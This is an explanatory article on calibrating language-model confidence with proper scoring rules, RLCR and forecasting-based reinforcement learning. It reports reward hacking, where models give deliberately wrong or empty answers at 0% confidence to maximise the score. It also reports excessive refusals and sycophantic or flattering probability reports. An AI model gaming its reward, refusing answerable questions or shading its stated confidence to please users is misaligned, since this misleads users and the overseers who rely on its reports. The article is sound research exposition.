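Most studies of confidence in language models also give a calibration error. To compute the usual version, expected calibration error, researchers sort the claims into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them. Within each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of claims that proved true, then average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share true in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

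Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, and N is the total. If a model makes 100 claims at 80% confidence and 60 prove true, that bin has a gap of 0.20.

A low calibration error doesn't mean forecasts are informative. Suppose 60 out of 100 new restaurants survive their first year. A forecaster who gives every restaurant a 60% chance of surviving has a calibration error of zero, even without reading any of their business plans.

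The Brier score can distinguish this forecaster from a better one. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. In the terms used by Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, the split is:

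Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Computing the parts starts with grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of claims in its group that proved true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the base rate, which is the share of all claims that proved true. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and the forecaster has no control over it.

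Suppose another forecaster can sort the restaurants into two groups of 50, where 40 restaurants survive in one group and 20 in the other. A third forecaster sorts them equally well but tells the owners what they want to hear.

| Forecaster | Reports | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Informed and honest | 80% or 40% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0 |
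| Informed but flattering | 95% or 65% | 0.0425 | 0.040 | 0.2425 | 0.20 |

The flatterer's Brier score is slightly worse than that of the forecaster who knows nothing about the individual restaurants. Anyone with the records could recover the lost accuracy by translating "95%" into 80% and "65%" into 40%. This works only because the flatterer gives every owner in a group the same number. If the reports varied with how hopeful each owner sounded, the same number would correspond to different probabilities for different owners.

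In a small real example from Brier's paper, forecasters gave probabilities of rain for ten occasions, three of them rainy. Their forecasts scored 0.095, while always saying 30% would have scored 0.21. (Brier's own figures are twice these because he counted the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately.) The forecasters did better because they could tell wet occasions from dry ones. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that proper scores in general can be split in a similar way, so the others reward discrimination too.

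In language models too, one measure of confidence can be better calibrated than another but worse at discriminating between correct and wrong answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) compared ways of extracting confidence from a model that answered 63% of a set of factual questions correctly. The average probability of the tokens in its answer was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one in about 72% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, but the calibration error was 0.36. A simple classifier reading the model's internal state had a calibration error of only 0.10 but ranked just 55% of pairs correctly. The Brier score was 0.36 for token probability and 0.24 for the classifier. Stating 63% every time would have scored 0.23, slightly better than the classifier and much better than token probability.

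Even the base rate is hard to interpret for an assistant. Merkle and Hartman note that the standard way of splitting the Brier score into parts assumes repeated questions about the same kind of event, such as rain. Across unrelated questions, the share of "yes" answers depends partly on whether the writer asked if a restaurant would survive or if it would close. A developer can still average Brier scores over such a mixture, but should be cautious about interpreting the separate parts.

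### What an approval term does to the best report

A developer can add a reward that depends only on the outcome without changing the model's incentive to report honestly. For instance, a bonus every time the answer is yes raises the expected reward of every report equally. This relies on the model having no influence over the outcome, an assumption that Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace to McCarthy's 1956 paper.

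An approval term depends on the report itself, so it does change which report is best. Suppose the user likes high probabilities and the approval reward is a × q, where a measures how much approval counts. Then:

expected reward = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + aq

Setting the slope to zero gives a best report of p + a/2, capped at 1. If the belief p is 30%, the best report is 40% with an approval weight a of 0.2, and 80% with a weight of 1. The score still pulls the report towards the evidence, but any positive weight on approval makes the best report higher than the honest one. With the log score, this kind of bonus also inflates the report but can never push it to certainty.

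Users may instead like to hear their own view. If the user puts the probability at v, a developer can represent this with a penalty of k(q − v)². The best report becomes:

q = (p + kv) / (1 + k)

This is a weighted average of the model's belief and the user's opinion. If approval carries a fifth of the total weight, k is 0.25. For a user who is 90% sure, a model with a belief of 80% should report 82%, while a model with a belief of 30% should report 42%. The distortion grows with the disagreement between the model and the user, so it is largest for the users who most need correcting.

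Leng and colleagues found that some reward models give higher scores to high stated confidence, which causes a different distortion. Suppose, for illustration, that approval adds b(q − ½)², so that reports further from 50% earn more. As long as b is below 1, the best report is 1/(1 − b) times as far from 50% as the belief is. With b at 0.5, a belief of 70% becomes a report of 90%, and 30% becomes 10%. The model overstates its confidence in both directions, even though the formula doesn't include anyone's opinion.

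These formulas describe rewards at their optimum, which a trained model may not reach, and real approval won't follow such neat curves. Still, they show that mixing the two signals means a compromise over the stated probability, unless the developer finds an approval signal that depends only on the rest of the answer.

Even without adding approval, a developer can spoil a proper score by counting some outcomes more heavily than others. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows this with a forecaster who prefers earlier rewards. If questions that end in "yes" count double, a forecaster who believes the probability of "yes" is 30% gets the best expected score by reporting 46%.

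Standard GRPO has a subtler version of this problem because it divides rewards by the standard deviation within each group of responses. All the responses to one forecasting prompt share the same outcome. When reports cluster around 0.3, raising the report slightly improves the Brier reward by 1.4 times the change if the answer is yes, and worsens it by 0.6 times the change if the answer is no. If the answer is yes 30% of the time, these effects cancel on average, since 0.3 × 1.4 equals 0.7 × 0.6. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two effects equally strong, so the more frequent "no" outcomes outweigh the "yes" outcomes and training pushes the report towards zero. A developer who wants honest probabilities from GRPO should leave that division out.

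### The user's opinion as evidence

So far the user's view has been a source of bias, but it may also contain information. Suppose a model's belief is 30% before the user says anything. The user then says the answer is yes, and users like this one are right 70% of the time whichever way the truth lies. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5

The honest report is now 50%. Staying at 30% lowers expected reward by 0.04 and jumping to 80% lowers it by 0.09, so the score penalises a model both for ignoring the user and for flattering them. If users like this one were right 90% of the time, the honest report would be 79%, and almost the same jump would be warranted.

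A user's prediction is less informative when they hope for a particular outcome. If restaurant owners predict success in 90% of the cases where they succeed and 70% of the cases where they fail, an owner's optimism should raise a 30% estimate of success only to about 36%. An owner's pessimism is rarer and deserves more weight. It should lower the estimate from 30% to 12.5%.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tests for sycophancy using the same principle. A model gives a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a third party's opinion, and then with the user's. The paper measures sycophancy as the extra shift when the opinion is the user's. It calls a model sycophantic if it moves from 70% to 95% given only the user's opinion. By Bayes' rule, that shift would be correct if the user is right about 89% of the time, so whether it is sycophantic depends on how reliable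 the user is. The third-party comparison helps, but a restaurant owner has seen the accounts and also badly wants the restaurant to succeed, while a stranger has neither that knowledge nor that bias. Recorded outcomes could show whether the owner's knowledge or bias matters more.

*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) treats a model's response to a user's certainty, without any new content, as a response to social pressure. Under a proper scoring rule, the honest report should move further for users who say they are certain than for users who say they are guessing, but only if the certain users are right more often.

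In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models multiple-choice questions with a wrong answer endorsed in the prompt. The models followed the endorsement more often as the source's stated record of accuracy rose. They followed apparently credible sources far more often than they followed users, though they gave an unsupported claim more weight if it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. The researchers conclude that much factual sycophancy comes from giving a claim too much weight as evidence, rather than from trying to please whoever made it. A proper scoring rule suits that kind of error because giving a claim too much weight lowers the expected score, whatever the model's reason for doing so.

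Their results also show the danger of simply discouraging agreement. They measured how often models switched to a suggested answer on a set of questions. For half of these, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested one was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy also made the models less willing to follow credible sources. A flat penalty on agreement could have the same effect, while a proper score would also penalise models for keeping an answer without good reason.

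Shapira and colleagues argue that an update is warranted if the evidence available at the time supports it, even if the new answer turns out to be wrong. On a single question, scoring by outcomes can penalize a warranted update. But over many questions that look alike to the model, the reported probability with the best average score is the share of answers that prove true. That is the probability the evidence supported, provided that the training questions resemble those the model will get later.

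To teach a model sensible deference, the training set also needs users who are right about as often as real ones, with the same clues about which of them to believe. A model learns nothing about deference from prompts that contain no user opinion. If developers attach random opinions to yes-or-no questions, the model scores best by ignoring users. If they borrow prompts from sycophancy tests in which the user is always wrong, it scores best by treating a user's "yes" as proof that the answer is "no".

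### What the stated number leaves out

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only in the probability it scores. An assistant could tell the restaurant owner "60%" and add that two in five such businesses close within a year, or it could say "60%" and then write three paragraphs about how much customers will love the place. Both replies earn the same score, although they may leave the owner with very different expectations. The score would not change even if the assistant went on to call failure unthinkable.

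A proper scoring rule also doesn't penalize omission. If the owner asks only whether the restaurant will survive its first year, a model that forecasts this honestly gets full credit even if it doesn't mention that the lease contains a ruinous rent increase in year three. Letting the model choose which claims to score could make this worse, because an honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25 on a claim with a 50% chance of being true, but only about 0.01 on one with a 99% chance. The model would score best by forecasting that the restaurant will open on Monday as planned and not saying whether it will make money.

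Under a mixed reward, the approval term would still apply to the unscored prose. The scoring rule penalizes flattery in the number but not in the surrounding text, so training could move the flattery into the text.

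## Rewarding an answer and its stated confidence together

So far the forecaster has chosen only a probability for a fixed claim. When a user asks an open question, the assistant chooses both the answer and how sure to sound. A scoring rule can grade the stated probability that the assistant's own answer is correct, but the assistant can then raise its score by picking an answer whose correctness is easier to predict.

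### The deliberately wrong answer

If the reward is just the negative Brier score, an assistant can maximize it by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Suppose a user asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the assistant's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 60% confidence scores −0.24 on average, while answering "Napoleon" with 0% confidence scores 0, the highest possible. Using a strictly proper rule doesn't prevent this, because both confidence reports are honest.

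Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness on factual questions and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. This reduced its accuracy from 63% to zero but gave it a perfect Brier score and a calibration error of zero.

Their remedy is RLCR, short for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards", which adds a point for a correct answer:

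reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and q is the stated confidence. An answer with success probability p earns p from the first term on average. With an honest report, the Brier term costs p(1 − p), so the best expected reward is:

p − p(1 − p) = p²

Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove both parts and show that the method works with any bounded proper score if the reward for correctness is large enough.

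The log score is unbounded, and it fails here because an answer that is certain to be wrong can earn more than one that may be right. If a correct answer earns one point, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated at 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated at 0% confidence, earns 0. The table gives the best expected reward under four schemes.

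| Chance that the answer is right | Brier alone | RLCR | Correctness plus doubled Brier | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

With the log score, a nonsense answer scores better on average than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving more points for correctness lowers that threshold but never removes it. A developer can still use the log score if the stated confidence is also limited. When confidence must stay between about 0.5% and 99.5%, awarding 5.3 points for correctness is enough to remove the threshold.

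### When models exploit it

Damani and colleagues tested the log score's weakness on a small task. A model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities, then had to predict the next draw. It could also output an invalid option. When trained with correctness plus the log score, the model chose the invalid option with 0% confidence almost every time. The RLCR model made real predictions and got 34% of them right.

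On ordinary factual questions, the log version did not collapse, answering 59.5% correctly compared with 62.1% for RLCR. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a partial version of the problem in a smaller model in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They removed some of the source passages that the model needed, then split the questions by difficulty. The model rewarded for correctness plus the log score answered 20% of the easy questions and 2% of the hard ones correctly, compared with 63% and 21% for a model rewarded only for correctness. Doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy less, but the relative drop was still largest on hard questions, as the theory predicts.

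Both flawed rewards drove accuracy to zero on one set of mathematics problems, but the doubled Brier penalty barely reduced it on another. Some of the responses that exploited the reward said "Unknown" with 0% confidence. That is better than a confident mistake, but the user loses a guess that may have had a 40% chance of being right.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, leaving out its division by standard deviation, which distorts probabilities. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They trained another version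 on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

They compared RLCR with ordinary outcome-based training, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. The last two columns average results over datasets the models had not trained on, six for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
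|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics: warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

The difference in accuracy on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error, which is about three points either way. The model trained only on correctness assigned near-certain confidence to almost every answer, so its confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the RLCR model's confidence was higher for the correct one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

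An average calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. On CommonsenseQA, an easy multiple-choice test, the RLCR model got 91% right but was so underconfident that its calibration error was 0.30. The overconfident model had an error of only 0.09 because the test was easy enough that its near-certainty was close to its actual accuracy.

RLCR can lower a model's confidence in a wrong answer without correcting the answer, as happened with the Jerlov question. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained only on correctness named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model named "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence and noted that this was not a well-known figure in the field, so a user would know not to rely on the answer.

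The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09. A developer could also keep the assistant's reward unchanged and train a second model to predict when the assistant's answers are right. A classifier of the same size had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other datasets, close to RLCR's results, but this approach requires running two large models.

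The "warm-up" in the last row was an attempt to improve the analyses, which tended to be generic in mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved, but accuracy on other datasets fell to 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%. Much of this drop came from a formatting habit the model had picked up from mathematics. It often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Accuracy rose to 49.8% when the researchers added a short instruction to the prompt telling the model not to do this.

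### Training only the confidence

Another way to close the loophole is to stop the reward from affecting the choice of answer. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its answer first, then states its confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step. Training treats the answer as fixed and adjusts only the confidence step. The reward is a log score, with probabilities limited to between 0.001 and 0.999. The log score is safe here because the model can't raise its reward by switching to a worse answer.

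Rewarding Doubt trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and accuracy stayed at 63%. Leng and colleagues' two methods for calibrating approval-based training left the error at 0.33 and 0.36 on the same test, although Rewarding Doubt had the advantage of training on checked answers from that dataset. The improvement transferred unevenly to other datasets. Calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but barely changed on CommonsenseQA.

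Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach. They took a model already trained for correctness and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. The model kept its accuracy, but its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and it was much worse than RLCR at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They suggest that learning both skills together may help, or that the earlier training had left a poor starting point.

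Holding the answer fixed and training only the stated confidence has a more basic drawback for agreement bias. If a model repeats a user's mistake, this method can teach it to state low confidence in the mistake but, unlike RLCR, doesn't reward it for giving a better answer.

### One reward for many levels of caution

RLCR's reward is the sum of two goals. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) arrive at the same formula from the needs of different users, which suggests that the sum isn't arbitrary. Someone looking for ideas may want any answer with at least a 20% chance of being right, while someone checking a drug dose may want no answer below 99%. Each user's threshold, t, is the lowest chance of being right at which they want an answer.

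The first version put a confidence threshold t in the prompt, following a framework by Kalai and colleagues. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is better than saying "I don't know" only if the model is more than 75% sure. This failed in training because the model refused about equally often whatever threshold it was given. It also refused too often even when wrong answers lost no points.

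So they asked the model for a confidence q and worked out what each user would receive. Users with a threshold at or below q see the answer, and the rest see a refusal. On a rescaled version of the payoffs, a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1, and a refusal 2t − 1. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average payoff is:

- for a correct answer, q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²
- for a wrong answer, −q + (q − q²) = −q²

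These are exactly RLCR's rewards. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that every reward of this type that closes the loophole is an average over thresholds, possibly with a fixed bonus for being right. Choosing between such rewards therefore means deciding which users' caution should count most. For example, giving extra weight to very bold and very cautious users produces a log score with limits.

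Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with the evenly weighted reward, then tested it on 100 very hard problems. It answered 39.5% correctly, compared with 36.1% after ordinary outcome-based training, and its calibration error fell from 0.56 to 0.18. They also tested the model, without further training, on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, which they describe as evidence of a transferable skill. But the model answered only about 6% of those questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 implies that its average confidence was still around 50%.

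The model also gave a confidence for each step of a solution, which is closer to what an assistant would need in a long reply. Only the final answer could be checked against an answer key, so the reward had to combine the step confidences into one number. Multiplying them leaves individual steps overconfident. Ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, which is sensible for a wrong solution, even though 80% is far too high for the faulty steps. Using the lowest step confidence instead worked better, because the model then had to identify the weakest step.

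Models still have difficulty following a stated confidence threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% sure. It also cites a case in which training with a refusal option produced a model that always refused. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method meant to overcome the failure that Wu and colleagues reported. Asking the model for a probability avoids the problem, because the user or a simple program can then apply the threshold.

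### Whether calibration costs accuracy

RLCR's theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy and calibration conflict. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with several different rewards. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics exam, the RLCR model answered 32.8% of questions correctly, compared with 40.0% for a model rewarded only for correctness. The corresponding figures on a set of programming problems were 26.7% and 32.0%.

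Their explanation starts from an overconfident model that tends to be more confident when it is correct. Making correct responses more common raises its average confidence, while better calibration seems to require lowering it. They prove that in this case the gradients for the two goals, the directions in which training would move the model, conflict.

The proof holds accuracy fixed, but an overconfident model can also become better calibrated by getting more answers right. If the calibration loss is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, the conflict disappears once the calculation lets accuracy change. The proposition therefore applies to a calibration target that, unlike RLCR's reward, leaves out the model's ability to improve.

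There may be a simpler reason for the losses. Under RLCR, a correct answer given with confidence q earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q², a difference of 2q. Under the ordinary reward, the difference is always 1. At 10% stated confidence, the RLCR difference is only 0.2, so training reinforces correct answers less on the problems the model finds hardest.

The results mostly fit this account. When Ma and colleagues asked both models to state their confidence, RLCR was behind on both AIME exams but ahead on all three easier mathematics tests, with an overall gap of less than one point. Tan and colleagues tested another reward that closes the loophole but, at low confidence, gives a correct answer only about half as much reward as RLCR does. On one mathematics dataset, the model trained with it solved 33% of the easy problems, compared with 51% for RLCR's reward and 53% for rewarding correctness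 alone. The differences were small on their other datasets.

Ma and colleagues propose rewarding the two parts of a response separately. The reasoning and answer earn points for correctness, and the stated confidence earns more the closer it comes to a target. That target combines whether this answer was right with the share of the model's attempts at the same question that were right. The resulting model answered 60.8% of the mathematics questions correctly, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, with similar calibration error (0.128 and 0.139). Tan and colleagues object that the confidence reward isn't a proper score because it uses the absolute difference between confidence and target. If the target were a single right-or-wrong outcome, this penalty would favour reports of 0% or 100%, so the method depends on averaging several attempts.

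Other researchers report no trade-off between performance and calibration. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) trains agents on the gap between their predicted success and the actual result, and reports gains in both.

### Answer keys and absent users

All of these experiments need a way to check answers, such as an answer key or programming tests. The model therefore learns the probability that the checker will accept its answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is true. One HotpotQA question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. The key lists the answer as "Lithuanian-born French", and the researchers required an exact match, so a reasonable answer would count as wrong. A key also forces the model to be specific. Because RLCR gives higher rewards for answers that are more likely to be correct, an assistant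 free to choose how specific to be would score better with "European" than with "French".

The prompts also contain no user opinions, so the experiments show that scoring can reduce overconfidence but don't test whether it reduces agreement bias. The reward still favors keeping the answer that the model considers more likely to be correct. Suppose a user insists on an answer that the model gives a 15% chance, while its own answer has an 80% chance. Keeping its own answer earns 0.64 on average. Switching to the user's answer averages 0.02 if the model honestly reports 15% confidence, and −0.40 if it claims 80%.

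An approval bonus could undo this most easily when the two answers are close in probability. If the model gives its own answer a 50% chance of being correct and the user's answer 40%, their expected rewards are 0.25 and 0.16. A bonus of 0.1 for agreeing would be enough to make the model endorse the user's answer while still honestly reporting 40% confidence in it.

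## Training models on the outcomes of real events

Much of what people ask an assistant is about things nobody knows yet, such as whether a restaurant will survive its first year. Answer keys for mathematics or trivia don't cover such questions, but developers can train a model to answer them by having it forecast real events and scoring the forecasts against what happened. Most forecasting questions ask for the probability of a fixed claim, so the model can't raise its score by switching to an easier answer.

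### Turning past events into forecasting questions

Waiting for events to happen would make training very slow, so developers mostly use past events that occurred after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when they stopped collecting text for it. A model with a mid-2024 cutoff, for example, can forecast an election held that November, and the developer can score the forecast immediately. The prompt usually includes news from before a chosen forecast date, since a human forecaster would also read the news first.

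Training on the outcomes of real events works only if those outcomes stay hidden from the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leak. In parametric leakage, the model's pretraining data includes information about the outcome. In feature leakage, the outcome reaches the model through its prompt or its searches. Restricting a search engine to earlier dates doesn't fully prevent feature leakage, because publishers update old articles and later events can affect how the search engine ranks its results (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*).

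The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose that in March a developer collects questions that have already resolved, and one of them is whether a minister will resign before December. That question could have resolved by March only if the minister had resigned. A model trained on many questions like this would learn to predict yes.

Leaked answers in test questions make a forecaster look better than it is. In training, they can make the forecaster worse, because the model can be rewarded for finding the answer in its prompt without learning to weigh evidence.

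### A forecaster trained on Polymarket

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to forecast the answers to 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and collected news headlines from before that date. The model read the question and the headlines, reasoned in text and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score. A response with no readable probability received −1, the worst possible reward.

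Later runs added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. Training used each question once, in date order, because repeating questions after their outcomes were known led to severe overfitting.

The test set had 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. To avoid favoring events that happened early, the researchers kept only questions whose original closing date had passed when they built the dataset. They also used OpenAI's o3 model to find and remove questions whose headlines contained information from after the forecast date.

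| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with GRPO, modified | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like GRPO, compares each reward with a baseline. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The lead over o1 is small, and combining seven forecasts may account for part of it, since ReMax scored 0.199 with the original 10,000 questions and without combining forecasts. Because o1 dates from late 2024, the result is also weak evidence of how such a forecaster would compare with current models.

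Most of the improvement seems to come from better discrimination. The Brier score fell by 0.025, while the square of the calibration error fell only from about 0.008 to 0.004. The miscalibration part of the Brier score is at least as large as that square. The calculation is rough because the miscalibration part is larger when the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies vary between bins.

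The researchers also simulated betting one share on every test question, buying "yes" when the model's probability was above the market price and "no" when it was below. Bets based on the ReMax forecasts made a profit of $52 on an outlay of $433, compared with a profit of $39 for o1. Nearly all of the $52 came from questions that the market had priced between 40% and 60%. When the price was closer to 0% or 100%, betting against the market did no better than chance. The model was therefore less accurate than the market overall, but its forecasts contained some information that the price did not reflect.

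### Why standard GRPO produces overconfidence

When Turtel and colleagues used standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model described the chance as "almost zero" and then output 0.000. When the researchers left out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

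The division can have a strong effect. For example, suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and GRPO samples two reports, 0.9 and 1.0.

| | Event happens (90%) | Event doesn't happen (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reporting 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| Reward for reporting 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Advantage of 1.0 without the division | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 |
| Advantage of 1.0 with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

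The advantage of reporting 0.9 is the same number with the opposite sign, so training favours the honest report only without the division. As with the 30% event earlier, the division gives a win and a loss equal weight, although here the loss is 19 times as large as the win. Even for an event with a 60% chance, the more extreme of two reports above 60% has an average advantage of +0.2 with the division, so training keeps pushing reports towards certainty.

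The Brier score is still strictly proper here, but the algorithm no longer maximises it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive an approximate formula for larger groups. For an event with probability p, the average advantage of report q is about:

p × (S(q,1) − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) × (S(q,0) − μ₀) / σ₀

S(q,1) is the score for reporting q when the event happens, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation of the sampled reports' scores in that case. S(q,0), μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities when it doesn't. If σ₁ and σ₀ are equal, dividing by the standard deviation does no harm, and they are roughly equal when the model's reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1. As reports gather above 50%, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, so the penalty for overconfidence counts for less. Reports then move higher, which widens the imbalance. Switching to the log score, which Bereket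 and Leskovec used in their experiments, doesn't help.

They first tested a minimal model on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With standard GRPO, the model gave the lowest allowed probability in every category below 50% and the highest in every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments by estimating the probability that disrupting one gene would strongly affect a feature of a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Counting forecasts above 50% as "yes", accuracy was 67% and 68%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

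After Turtel and colleagues removed the division, some responses switched between Chinese and English or broke off into ungrammatical fragments. The researchers then deducted reward for passages in other languages, nonsense and missing explanations, and offered a bonus for good explanations. With these additions and the larger dataset, the text improved and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme. A Brier score doesn't measure the text around the probability, so even a specialised forecaster needed a second reward for its prose.

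### Questions written from the news

People write prediction-market questions by hand, which limits the supply. Most of these questions have only two possible answers, so a model with poor reasoning can still pick the right one about half the time. Chandak and colleagues instead generated open-ended questions from news articles, such as who Ukraine's parliament would confirm as prime minister by July 17, 2025. The model has to name a person and give a probability that the name is right.

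DeepSeek-V3 wrote three questions for each of 248,321 articles from five outlets, including Forbes, CNN and the Hindustan Times. Each question came with background, resolution criteria and a short answer taken from the article. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, then checked the questions.

| Stage | Questions remaining |
|---|---|
| Generate three questions per article | 744,963 |
| Drop questions that the article doesn't clearly settle, or that aren't about the future | 295,274 |
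| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Rewrite or drop questions that reveal the answer | 150,500 |
| Drop unsuitable types of answer, such as numbers | 62,279 |
| Keep events resolved after January 1, 2024 | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the questions that reached the fourth stage contained the answer, even though the model was instructed to leave it out. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed improved it, but training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more. Building the training set cost about $2,200, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to collecting such questions.

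The researchers took background articles from a fixed news archive instead of a search engine, and used only those published at least a month before the event. They added up to five short extracts to each prompt, which raised accuracy by 9–18 percentage points across the models they tested.

Their comparison of rewards needs some translation. They call one of the rewards the "Brier score", but their appendix shows that it equals the combined reward in RLCR, the method that scores an answer and its stated confidence together. It already includes a point for a correct answer. Their own reward, "accuracy plus Brier", adds a second point:

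reward = 2c − (q − c)²

If a model has probability p of being right and honestly states it, its expected score is p + p² under the new reward, compared with p² under RLCR's. For a guess with a 10% chance of being right, that is 0.11 instead of 0.01. Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence scores zero under either reward, so the extra point gives the model much more reason to make unlikely guesses. Consistent with this, the model said "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its responses under RLCR's reward, compared with about 4% under the new one. The new reward also produced higher accuracy and an equally good confidence score. Rewarding accuracy alone gave a worse confidence score than always stating 0%.

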